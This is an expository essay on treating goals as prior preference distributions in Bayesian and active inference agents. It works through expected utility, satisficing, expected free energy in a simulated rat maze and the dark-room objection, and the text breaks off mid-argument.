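# Prior Preferences as Goals in Bayesian Agents, and What They Imply for Bounded Rationality

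## Beliefs, utilities and limits: the ideas needed

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists use it both as a standard for good decisions and as a rough model of people, animals and machines. The agent also needs a goal, because beliefs alone do not determine what it should do. This goal is usually expressed as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It can instead be expressed as a second probability distribution, called a prior preference, which assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. This approach is best known from active inference, a theory in neuroscience.

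Theorists disagree about whether this is more than a change of notation. The disagreement matters most when information is hard to get and when the agent lacks the time for a perfect calculation.

### Expected utility

A cook has enough eggs in the bowl for a small omelette, and one more egg on the counter that may be rotten. If she cracks it into the bowl she gets either a large omelette or a ruined one. (The example goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage.) Suppose she puts the chance of a fresh egg at 0.9, and gives the large omelette a utility of 1, the small one 0.8 and the ruined one 0. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the average utility of its possible outcomes $o$, weighted by their probabilities:

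$$EU(a) = \sum_o Q(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $Q(o \mid a)$ is the predicted distribution, the agent's belief about which outcomes the action will lead to. Cracking the egg scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Leaving it scores 0.8, so the cook should crack it.

An obvious complaint is that nobody carries such numbers around. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern met it in 1944 by starting from preferences and deriving the numbers. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of consequences with known probabilities. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, the ranking must satisfy four axioms:

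- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

A representation theorem proves that any ranking that obeys such axioms is the ranking some utility function would produce through expected utility. To construct that function, we assign the large omelette a utility of 1 and the ruined one 0, then find the gamble between those two that the cook considers exactly as good as a small omelette for certain. Continuity guarantees that such a gamble exists. If it offers the large omelette with probability 0.8, the small omelette has a utility of 0.8. Independence lets us replace each outcome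 in any lottery with its equivalent gamble, so every lottery reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. If the cook's preferences obey the axioms, she chooses as if she did this arithmetic, even if she never does it.

Her preferences don't require the scale to run from 0 to 1. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, the three omelettes get 15, 13 and 5, and cracking scores 14 against 13, so the order is the same. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would also preserve the order, and Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. Ratios of differences in utility don't change either. On both scales, the difference between the large omelette and the small one is a quarter of the difference between the small one and the ruined one. Ratios of the utilities themselves do change, so "twice as much utility" has no meaning. Philosophers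 disagree about what the number stands for. Some think it measures something real, such as strength of desire, and others treat it as only a convenient summary of preferences.

Savage's 1954 version does not take probabilities as given. His agent chooses among acts, which assign a consequence to each possible state of the world. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen, the choice between them should depend only on their consequences when it does happen. From axioms of this sort he derived a unique probability function and a utility function that is again unique up to scale and zero point. In principle, an observer who saw enough of such an agent's choices could therefore infer both what it believes and what it wants.

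The result assumes that each consequence has the same utility in every state, which matters for anyone who wants to turn goals into probabilities. Without that assumption, choices no longer determine beliefs. If we change the cook's probability that the egg is fresh from 0.9 to 0.5, we can compensate by multiplying all her utilities in the fresh state by 1.8 and all those in the rotten state by 0.2. The expected utility of cracking the egg is still 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 = 0.9, and that of leaving it is still 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. Her choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, so dividing that product into a belief and a desire takes a further assumption.

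Standard expected utility theory keeps beliefs and utilities separate. The probability that an egg is rotten should depend on evidence about the egg, while the utility of a ruined omelette should depend on what the cook cares about. A change in one should not by itself change the other, so a cook who thinks the egg is fresher because she is hungry is making a mistake. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) lists this separation among the convictions that expected utility theory has spread, along with two others: that options with equal expected utility are equivalent, and that randomising can never beat the best fixed choice. All three become questionable once goals are expressed as probabilities or thinking uses up limited resources.

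### Learning about what is hidden

Before deciding, the cook can put the egg in a glass of water, since old eggs tend to float. Suppose a rotten egg floats with probability 0.8 and a fresh one with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule gives her new belief about the state $s$ of the egg once she has seen the outcome $o$ of the test:

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\, P(s)}{P(o)}$$

$P(s)$ is her prior, the belief she held before the test, and the left-hand side is her posterior. If the egg floats, likelihood times prior is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "rotten" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "fresh". Dividing 0.08 by the total, 0.17, gives a probability of about 0.47 that the egg is rotten. Her utilities are unchanged, but cracking the egg now has an expected utility of only 0.53, which is lower than that of the small omelette.

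The egg's condition is a hidden state, meaning that the cook cannot see it directly and has to infer it from outcomes that depend on it. An outcome is anything the agent observes or ends up with, so the floating egg and the finished omelette both count. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) uses the standard formal model for such problems, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP consists of states, actions and observations, together with the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the probability of each observation in each state. When the agent can see the state directly, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

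An agent in such a world relies on its own model of the two rules, which may be wrong, and corrects that model with experience. It therefore has to infer the current state, the consequences of its plans and the rules themselves from the same observations. In principle, Bayes' rule is enough for all three inferences. Torresan and colleagues note that an exact solution is often intractable, which is why active inference uses approximate Bayesian inference.

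### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_o P(o) \ln P(o)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the maximum for two outcomes. The cook's first belief about the egg, 0.9 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats, and certainty has an entropy of zero. After the egg floats, her belief is close to even and its entropy rises to 0.691 nats, so a single observation can leave an agent less sure than before. But averaged over the possible results of a test, updating by Bayes' rule never raises entropy, and here the average falls to 0.212 nats.

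Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_o Q(o) \ln \frac{Q(o)}{P(o)}$$

If cracking an egg from a doubtful carton is equally likely to give an intact or a ruined omelette, the distribution $Q$ gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. A second distribution, $P$, gives 0.9 to intact and 0.1 to ruined. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats. Swapping $Q$ and $P$ gives 0.368 nats, so the divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if $Q$ gives any chance to an outcome that $P$ rules out.

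*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) splits the divergence into two parts, which makes it easier to see how an agent can keep it small. The first part is the negative entropy of $Q$. The second is expected surprise, the average of −ln $P(o)$ over the outcomes that $Q$ predicts. In the example, the parts are −0.693 and 1.204, which again sum to 0.511. An agent can therefore reduce the divergence by steering towards outcomes that are likely under $P$, or by keeping its predicted outcomes spread out, which raises the entropy. Minimising expected surprise is equivalent to maximising expected utility with ln $P(o)$ as the utility. The entropy term has no counterpart in expected utility.

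### Three things called a prior

When $P$ stands for what the cook wants, it is called a preference distribution and written $\tilde{P}$. Torresan and colleagues describe it as a distribution that determines the agent's goal by marking some states or observations as more likely for it. A value of 0.9 for "intact" means that the cook wants intact omelettes, and the odds of nine to one measure how strongly. It is not a forecast that nine omelettes in ten will survive. In the simplest scheme, which Kuhn calls the divergence objective, the agent picks the action whose predicted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from $\tilde{P}$. Active inference in general uses a fuller score, expected free energy, which also accounts for how informative the outcomes will be.

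The word "prior" can refer to three distinct things. The cook's 0.9 for a fresh egg is a prior belief about the world, and she ought to lower it if the egg floats. Her 0.9 for an intact omelette is a prior preference over outcomes, and news about the egg gives her no reason to change it. Suppose she also cracks the last egg into the bowl without thinking on seven mornings in ten. That 0.7 belongs to the distribution over actions she would follow without deliberating, often called a prior policy, which may reflect past successes or just habit.

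Authors do not always say which of these they mean. A software listing in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* uses "prior over future outcomes" for preferences and, on the next line, "prior over initial states" for a belief. In *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals*, priors over hidden states serve as goals and priors over actions represent habits. A "prior over states" may thus be a belief in one text and a desire in another. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* uses "prior beliefs" for both how the world is and the outcomes a person hopes to reach, then switches to "goals" for the hopes. A prior over plans need not be a habit either. Torresan and colleagues compute theirs from each plan's expected free energy, so it already depends on the goal. The safest test is to ask what would make the agent change the distribution: evidence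 about the world (a belief), a change in what it wants (a preference) or practice (a habit).

### When maximising is out of reach

The omelette problem takes only a few multiplications, but most decisions are harder to compute, and Savage saw that this difficulty also affects the theory's account of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things the person already knows, so complying fully with the theory means computing it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would lead to paradox.

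Ortega and colleagues point out that efficient algorithms can find the best policy for an MDP when the agent knows its rules, but that no efficient algorithm finds the exact best policy when the rules are unknown or the states are hidden. Agents that have to learn usually face unknown rules or hidden states.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued that a maximiser must foresee every possible outcome, put a definite value on each, rank them all consistently and know their probabilities. He saw no evidence that people do these computations, or could, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed simplifying the problem until a limited creature could solve it, chiefly by replacing the fine-grained utility scale with two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A chess player, for example, then looks for a good move rather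 than the best one. In two middle-game positions that Simon tried, eight moves by each side allowed roughly 10²⁴ legal variations, but a search of this kind examined fewer than 100.

His other example is the sale of a house. The owner sets an acceptable price, say 15,000 dollars, and takes the first offer above it. A rational seller prefers 25,000 to 16,000, but the offers may come one at a time, and she then has to answer each before she sees the next.

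In an appendix, Simon derived the optimal acceptable price for each day, which is what the seller can expect to get if she refuses that day's offer and chooses well from then on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and she must sell on the last day. The last day's offer averages $15,000, so the day before she should refuse anything less. With two days left, she can expect $16,250, because half the time she will accept an offer averaging $17,500 and half the time she will wait for the last offer, which averages $15,000. With three days left, she should therefore refuse anything below $16,250, and the prices for earlier days can be worked out the same way.

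The calculation is easy only because, in the example, she knows the distribution of offers for every remaining day. Real sellers rarely do. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in and gradually adjusts the price, without calculating any probabilities.

The price in this story is an aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. It tends to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce, and the fall is what keeps the search from going on for ever. His companion paper of 1956 turned from the chooser to the environment, asking how simple a creature's choice mechanism could be if its surroundings were kind enough, and there he used the word "satisfice" for doing well enough without optimising. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, defined satisficing as ending the search at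 the first alternative that meets the aspiration level. (He also credited the house sale to the 1956 paper, though it stands in the earlier one.)

Simon allowed that satisficing, with aspirations that adapt over time, might in the long run even match optimal choice net of search costs. But he objected to treating the satisficer as a maximiser who includes those costs in her calculation, because the seller usually does not know what further search will cost or bring in, so she cannot work out how to balance the two either. Ortega and colleagues keep a trade-off, but their agent weighs expected utility against the KL divergence between its final choice probabilities and its default distribution.

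## The view that goals are prior beliefs about outcomes

Supporters of active inference call the preference distribution a belief. On their account, an agent expects to end up in certain states, works out which plans would lead there, and acts to make the expectation come true, without needing a separate reward.

### Replacing the cost function

In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) object to standard decision theory on the grounds that saying good behaviour maximises value tells us little if "value" just means whatever good behaviour maximises. They also doubt that anyone could easily write down a reward function that explains why you are reading their paper. They propose replacing cost functions with prior beliefs about the states the agent will occupy, so that costly states become surprising ones. Surprise is again −ln P(o), but P is now the agent's own model of the world.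 The value of an observation is then ln P(o), so an agent increases value by avoiding surprise.

They make the replacement in two ways. The first is to work out the state transitions that an ordinary optimal controller's policy would produce and give them to the agent as a prior belief. The agent then acts to bring about the observation it considers most likely, and so does exactly what the controller would have done. This shows that beliefs can reproduce an optimal policy, but somebody has to find the policy first. In the second, the agent starts with only a belief about where it will finish and has to infer the moves itself.

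Friston and colleagues tested this view on a standard control problem. A car has to park partway up the side of a valley, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They divided position and velocity into 32 values each, which gives 1,024 states, and allowed five engine settings, from hard left to hard right. The agent knew how the car responds. Its goal was a prior belief that after 16 time steps it would be at the parking place with zero velocity. From this belief it inferred a sequence of pushes, moved away from the target and then reached it, changing its plan little along the way.

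*The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) uses graded goals. Its agent starts with a low offer and has up to 16 rounds in which to accept it or wait. While the agent waits, a high offer may replace the low one, or the low one may vanish. The paper assigns a utility of 4 to having accepted the high offer, 2 to having accepted the low one and 1 to each of three states in which the agent has accepted nothing. Exponentiating and normalizing these utilities gives a preference distribution with 0.78 on the high offer, 0.11 on the low one and 0.04 on each of the other three states.

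Friston and colleagues say that the agent "believes" it will end up with these frequencies. They describe the distribution as what the agent expects before it considers its current state. The 0.78 can't be its forecast once it has taken the rules into account, because its model of the game includes a high offer turning up at most about half the time. The agent then applies the divergence objective to the end states of its plans. In one run it waited, saw the high offer arrive in round 11 and took it. *The anatomy of choice*, a companion article by Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2014), summarizes the idea as "goals become prior beliefs".

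### One decision, step by step

Later work replaced the plain divergence with expected free energy. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) illustrates it with a simulated rat in a maze that has a centre, a left arm, a right arm and a cue arm. Either the left or the right arm is more likely to hold a reward, and the rat doesn't know which. A blue or green signal in the cue arm indicates which. The centre also shows blue or green, but at random. Once the rat enters the left or right arm, it cannot leave. In the paper, the rat compares ten plans of several moves each, but a single move is enough to show the arithmetic.

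The rat needs a generative model with its own versions of a POMDP's two rules. Under the outcome map, $P(o \mid s)$, the rat finds the reward in the correct arm with probability 0.9. Suppose it also finds the reward in the wrong arm with probability 0.1. The transition map, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, specifies where each move takes the rat. The rat's goal is a preference distribution over outcomes, $\tilde{P}(o)$. Parr and Friston have the rat prefer the reward to either colour, and either colour to finding nothing. Suppose the distribution assigns 0.65 to the reward, 0.15 to each colour and 0.05 to nothing.

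The rat begins by inferring its current state. It sees green in the centre, which is equally likely wherever the reward is, so its belief stays at 0.5 for each side. In a maze this small it can apply Bayes' rule exactly. In a larger world it would choose an approximate belief $Q(s)$ that makes the variational free energy as small as possible:

$$F = \sum_s Q(s) \ln \frac{Q(s)}{P(o, s)} = D_{KL}\big(Q(s) \,\|\, P(s \mid o)\big) - \ln P(o)$$

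The divergence can't be negative, so $F$ is never less than surprise, and it equals surprise only when $Q$ is the exact posterior. Lowering $F$ therefore improves the belief. (Friston and colleagues identify approximate inference of this kind with bounded rationality.)

Next, the rat scores each move by its expected free energy, $G(a)$, which is the expected value of −ln $\tilde{P}(o)$ minus the expected information gain. A lower score is better. In the cue arm the rat would certainly see a colour, so the first term is −ln 0.15, or 1.897. The colour would also remove all its uncertainty about the reward's location, a gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the score is 1.897 − 0.693 = 1.204.

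The rat turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\gamma G(a')}}$$

The number $\gamma$ is an inverse temperature, which active inference calls precision. A high value concentrates the probability on the best-scoring move.

| Move | Expected −ln P̃(o) | Information gain | Expected free energy | Probability, γ = 1 | Probability, γ = 8 |
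|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue arm | 1.897 | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Left arm | 1.713 | 0.368 | 1.345 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Right arm | 1.713 | 0.368 | 1.345 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Stay in centre | 1.897 | 0 | 1.897 | 0.15 | 0.002 |

On preferences alone, the rat would gamble on an arm, but information gain makes the cue the better choice. If the rat goes to the cue and sees the colour that means "right", it repeats the cycle with a new belief. The right arm now scores 0.687 and the left arm 2.739. Staying with the cue scores 1.897, because the rat can learn nothing more there. Parr and Friston's simulated rat also visited the cue first and then collected the reward.

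For longer plans, the agent adds up the expected free energy of each future step. In the agent that Torresan and colleagues describe, the exponent in the softmax also includes each plan's variational free energy so far, which lowers the probability of plans that fit badly with what the agent has already seen. To choose its next action, their agent adds up, for each possible action, the probabilities of all the plans that begin with it, then takes the action with the largest total.

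In the 2013 model, the agent infers its own inverse temperature, or precision, which most models of choice leave as a free parameter for the researcher to fit to behaviour. With the settings that Friston and colleagues used, the estimate is 8/(1 + D), where D is the agent's expected divergence from its goals, averaged over its plans. An agent that expects to match its preference distribution exactly has a precision of 8, and one that expects to miss it by 1 nat has a precision of 4. Precision is therefore higher when the goal looks more attainable. In the waiting game, it declined slowly, then jumped when the high offer came. In another run, it dropped when the low offer vanished. Friston and colleagues compare these changes to the firing of dopamine cells, though they show only that their simulation resembles the general pattern of such firing.

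### Two ways to write the same score

Expected free energy is variational free energy for an observation that hasn't happened yet, so the agent has to average over what it might see:

$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(s \mid a) - \ln P(o, s)\big]$$

The average is over states and outcomes together, with probability $P(o \mid s)\,Q(s \mid a)$. To bring in the goal, we write the joint probability $P(o, s)$ as $P(s \mid o)\,\tilde{P}(o)$, which puts the preference distribution where a forecast of outcomes would normally go. This gives the form used in the maze:

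$$G(a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \tilde{P}(o)\big]}_{\text{negative log-preference}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(s \mid o)}{Q(s \mid a)}\right]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

If $P(s \mid o)$ is the belief the agent would hold after updating $Q(s \mid a)$ on the outcome, Bayes' rule lets us swap one ratio for another:

$$\frac{P(s \mid o)}{Q(s \mid a)} = \frac{P(o \mid s)}{Q(o \mid a)}$$

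Substituting this and regrouping the terms gives the second form:

$$G(a) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big(Q(o \mid a) \,\|\, \tilde{P}(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid a)}\big[H(P(o \mid s))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes. Ambiguity is the noise that would remain in outcomes even if the agent knew the hidden state. (Economists usually mean known odds by "risk" and unknown odds by "ambiguity".) For the left arm, risk is 1.020 and ambiguity is 0.325, which again add up to 1.345. The cue arm has a risk of 1.204 and no ambiguity. The centre has the same risk, but its random colours add 0.693 of ambiguity.

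The plain divergence objective includes only the risk term. For these outcomes, it would send the rat straight into the left or right arm. It would also rank the cue arm and the centre equally, because the rat expects to see blue and green equally often in both. Expected free energy distinguishes the two because the colour is informative in the cue arm and random in the centre.

The two forms agree whenever the posterior in the first is exact. If the agent uses an approximation, the first form is higher by the expected KL divergence of the exact posterior from the approximate one. The forms can also differ if the goal is a distribution over hidden states. Torresan and colleagues use such a goal and measure risk between predicted and preferred states. Risk over states is at least as large as risk over the outcomes those states would produce, and the two are equal when each outcome reveals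 its state. Torresan and colleagues study that fully visible case, where ambiguity is zero. Their agent doesn't know the rules of its world, so they add two terms that reward it for learning the outcome and transition maps.

### The case for treating goals as beliefs

The biological argument starts from survival. A living thing spends most of its time in a small fraction of its possible states, and most of the others are fatal. The distribution of its states therefore has low entropy. If the organism has settled into a steady pattern, that entropy equals its average surprise over time, so it can stay in its usual states by avoiding surprise from moment to moment. Parr and Friston say that every constraint on a creature can enter its model as a prior belief. The preference distribution therefore describes the kind of creature the agent is.

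This is a good reason to think that surviving organisms behave as if they expected to stay alive, but a weaker reason to think that they store this expectation alongside their other beliefs. The steady pattern is also an idealisation, since animals grow, migrate and age.

Parr and Friston have a second argument, by contradiction, about beliefs over plans. If a creature minimised free energy but did not believe that it would choose plans with low expected free energy, it would infer and carry out other plans, and so would not be minimising free energy. The argument needs a formula for the free energy of future observations but doesn't determine which one. Their first derivation produces a prior over plans that does not depend on future observations. They find this unsatisfying and substitute expected free energy by definition. The argument therefore can't show that information gain belongs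 in the score, and critics dispute its inclusion on other grounds.

A more practical attraction is that goals and information share a unit, the nat. In the maze, going to the cue arm instead of the left arm gives up 0.184 nats of log-preference and gains 0.325 nats of information, and the rat can subtract one from the other. A designer who adds a curiosity bonus to an ordinary reward has to decide how much reward a nat of information is worth.

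However, the shape of the preference distribution still fixes that decision. If we square the rat's four preference probabilities and rescale them to add up to one, we get about 0.90 for the reward, 0.05 for each colour and 0.005 for nothing. The ranking of outcomes is the same, but every difference in log-preference has doubled. The cue arm's expected log-preference is now 0.368 nats lower than that of a gamble, which outweighs the same 0.325 nats of extra information, so the rat gambles on an arm. Friston and colleagues accept this consequence. In their 2013 model, relative utilities set the balance between exploring and exploiting, while precision scales both together. An analyst who writes down a preference distribution therefore also sets how much information counts relative to preferred outcomes, intentionally or not.

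The last argument is that an agent with prior preferences does not need reward. The 2012 paper appeals to the complete class theorem, which proves that any admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no other rule beats in every case) is optimal for at least one pair of prior belief and cost function. The pair need not be unique, because a change in the prior can offset a change in the cost function. Friston and colleagues therefore move the cost into the prior. But the theorem equally allows the two to stay separate, so moving the cost needs a further justification.

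They point to walking and handwriting, which involve loops. An agent that only moves to states of higher value can't follow a loop, because it would have to return to a state with a lower value than the one it just left. A prior belief about a trajectory can specify a loop directly. This is a fair point against value functions over states, but a reward for transitions between states could also favor a loop. The distinction between prior preferences and rewards is also less sharp in practice. Torresan and colleagues note that active inference researchers who use standard reinforcement learning tasks often treat the task's reward signal as the observation their agent prefers.

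### Putting preferences inside the model

Supporters of the standard scheme call the preference distribution a prior belief about outcomes, but Parr and Friston point out that it is not part of the generative model the agent uses to interpret its observations. It affects only the probabilities of plans. The rat compares its ordinary forecast, $Q(o \mid a)$, with $\tilde{P}(o)$, much as a standard agent would compare a forecast with a table of utilities.

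Their generalised free energy removes the oddity. It treats future observations as hidden states that time will reveal, so the agent holds beliefs about them as it does about anything else unseen. The preference distribution then enters the generative model, where it multiplies the outcome map:

$$P(o \mid s) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{Z}\, P(o \mid s)\, \tilde{P}(o)$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The preference factor is flat for past observations, so it doesn't change how the agent interprets them. For future observations, it pulls the agent's beliefs towards states that would produce preferred outcomes. The score for a future step becomes the sum of risk, ambiguity and a third term, complexity, which is the KL divergence of the agent's beliefs about future states from what its transition map predicts. Complexity penalises wishful thinking, so the agent favours plans that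 lead to good outcomes without much of it. The agent now uses a single quantity for both perception and planning, and needs no special prior over plans.

Parr and Friston ran both versions in the maze. The two rats made the same moves but had different expectations. At the start, both believed that they would visit the cue next. The standard rat then expected to stay there until the end of the trial, while the generalised rat expected to finish in one of the two arms that might hold the reward. The generalised rat's optimistic forecast was more accurate, because both rats went on to an arm. Parr and Friston compare this to shopping for dinner, because someone who did not believe that they would eat the dinner would have no reason to buy the ingredients.

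In this version, calling a goal a belief is accurate, because the preference changes what the agent thinks will happen. It may even change what the agent thinks is happening now. In the 2013 model, the agent's beliefs about its current state were already biased towards states from which it could reach the goal, and this bias grew with precision. At zero precision, the agent's perception is unbiased, but it has no basis for choosing between plans. Theorists who want beliefs to depend only on evidence will consider this bias a defect, but Friston and colleagues present it as matching the optimism that psychologists find in people.

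### The dark room

One objection to this view is that if living things avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in it. In a 2012 paper written as a conversation with Thornton and Clark, Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its senses. The signals in a dark room have low entropy, but a creature whose model predicts a rich and changing world will find them very surprising and leave. Animals that live in caves have models suited to caves.

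Suppose the room makes darkness certain, so the entropy of the agent's predicted outcomes is zero. If the agent's preference distribution gives darkness a probability of 0.01, the risk of staying is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. For a cave animal whose preference distribution gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the risk is 0.01 nats. This answers the original puzzle, because an outcome the agent can predict with certainty may still be improbable under its preference distribution.

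Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, separate this puzzle from the question of why people look for novelty. They explain novelty-seeking by the entropy term in the divergence objective. When several outcomes are about equally attractive, an agent does best to spread its visits among them, which would explain why people like variety in chocolate bars more than in cars. They also say that goal priors are fixed and do not depend on sensory input. Such a prior is a preference if we classify it by what would make the agent change it.

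In 2020 Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. Replying that the agent would get hungry doesn't help, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." Defenders must therefore say that the agent has predictions about itself, such as that it does not linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone think that this reply is either false, since people may make no such predictions, or trivially true, since a theorist can supply one for anything a person does. For example, a theorist could say that we dance because we predict that we won't stay still. They compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

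Critics also ask why a thirsty agent should drink rather than stop predicting that it will. If the prediction "I drink when thirsty" cannot change, people should be unable to fast or go on hunger strike. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that a goal is a prediction with high precision. Some predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth, and other predictions acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe this as a bias towards optimism, in which agents predict full bellies and stable blood sugar. Differences in precision allow one goal to override another, but the theory doesn't tell us in advance whether a hunger striker will eat.

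Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, give a different answer to the dark-room problem. An agent that minimises expected free energy is curious, and it soon has nothing left to learn in a dark room. If we give the agent flat preferences, with the same probability for every outcome, the log-preference term is equal for all plans and only information gain distinguishes them. The agent will leave the room if there is something to learn outside. But once it knows its surroundings, it will be indifferent between eating a meal and staying in the dark, so curiosity alone can't explain why a well-informed animal goes out to eat.

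The preference distribution alone has to explain why an agent leaves a dark room. In the calculation above, changing one preference probability from 0.01 to 0.99 turned an agent that leaves the dark into one that stays there, with the same room, knowledge and rule for choosing. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) credits expected free energy with solving the problem, but its explanation is that a human does not expect to spend long in a dark room while a bat might, which is again a difference in preferences. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want*, concludes that the free energy principle may escape the objection only by becoming a highly idealised model that is literally false.

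In the 2012 conversation, Friston says that his account of adaptive behaviour needs no principle beyond avoiding surprise. The dark room refutes that claim if it means that we can work out what an animal will pursue from the principle alone. Friston concedes in the same conversation that the principle is a characterisation of things that exist and not a mechanism. The objection doesn't undermine active inference as a method for writing down a goal and planning to reach it. Expected utility theory doesn't specify what anyone should want either, and its axioms aren't expected to explain people's preferences.

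## The view that beliefs and desires must be kept apart

An agent leaves the dark room because it wants something other than what it expects to see there. Critics of active inference think every agent needs this distinction between what it expects and what it wants, and that calling both "beliefs" obscures it. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, asks why utility should be proportional to probability. Someone born into poverty may correctly expect to go without basic goods, but this doesn't make going without them attractive.

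### One distribution in two roles

Gershman works out expected free energy for the case where its distribution over outcomes is the agent's own forecast. The expected negative log-preference becomes the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so the agent favours actions whose results are informative and predictable, and no outcome is good or bad in itself.

If we set $\tilde{P}(o)$ equal to $Q(o \mid a)$ for the rat in the maze, risk is zero for every move and only ambiguity is left: 0 for the cue arm, 0.325 for either side arm and 0.693 for the centre. The rat still goes to the cue arm. But it then stays there, even though it knows where the reward probably is, because it can predict the colour perfectly, while even the correct side arm has a one in ten chance of being empty.

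The preference distribution therefore has to differ from the forecast. Gershman identifies an evolutionary assumption behind the use of log prior probabilities as utilities. Ancestors who spent much time in bad states were less likely to reproduce, so perhaps we inherited the belief that such states are improbable. This might explain why most people expect to be warm and fed, but not why someone would keep that expectation after years of evidence to the contrary, or why people want such different things. Sun and Firestone mention an ascetic who would rather spend a day in solitary meditation than at a feast with friends.

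Gershman grants that utilities can always be written as log probabilities, but he says it is an empirical question whether a person's beliefs coincide with the preferences their behaviour reveals, citing his 2012 chapter with Nathaniel Daw, *Perception, action and utility: The tangled skein*. Choices alone may not answer that question, because a change in behaviour could come from new beliefs or new values, as the forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* points out. If theorists can choose the probabilities to fit the utilities, Gershman calls the result a "notational variant" of Bayesian decision theory. A theory that equates beliefs with preferences can make its own predictions if the two differ, but the example of poverty suggests that an agent that treated its real forecasts as its wants would be a poor model of a person.

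### Direction of fit

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit. A belief has a mind-to-world direction, so a mismatch with the world is a reason to revise the belief, whereas a desire has a world-to-mind direction, so a mismatch is a reason to act. For example, a cook who believes there is milk in the fridge should change her mind if there is none, but if she wants milk there, she should go to the shop.

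*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) connects the distinction between beliefs and desires to the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that explaining an action takes both a belief and a desire, that desires can't be reduced to beliefs, and that only desires have motivating force. The theory doesn't require beliefs and desires to be sentences in the head, such as "I want milk". *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) counts a pattern of activity in a sensory system as belief-like if it tracks what is probable, and a signal in a reward system as desire-like if it tracks what is valuable to the agent.

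Active inference describes perception and action as two ways of reducing the same prediction error, the mismatch between what the brain predicts and what it senses. Shea (2013), in *Perception versus action*, accepts that the computation may be the same but says the brain uses it differently in the two cases. In perception, the agent can remove the error without moving, by changing its expectation. But if its blood sugar is below target, it can't change the expectation and has to eat. A state that works like this is a goal, whatever a theorist calls it. Shea allows that there may be many intermediate cases, but he thinks active inference still has to explain why evidence revises some predictions while others stay fixed and cause movement.

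### The hungry agent

Suppose an agent expects to be well fed but finds itself hungry. It could remove the mismatch by eating, by giving up the expectation, or by coming to believe that it has already eaten. If it did either of the last two instead of eating, it would starve, even though giving up the expectation would leave it well informed.

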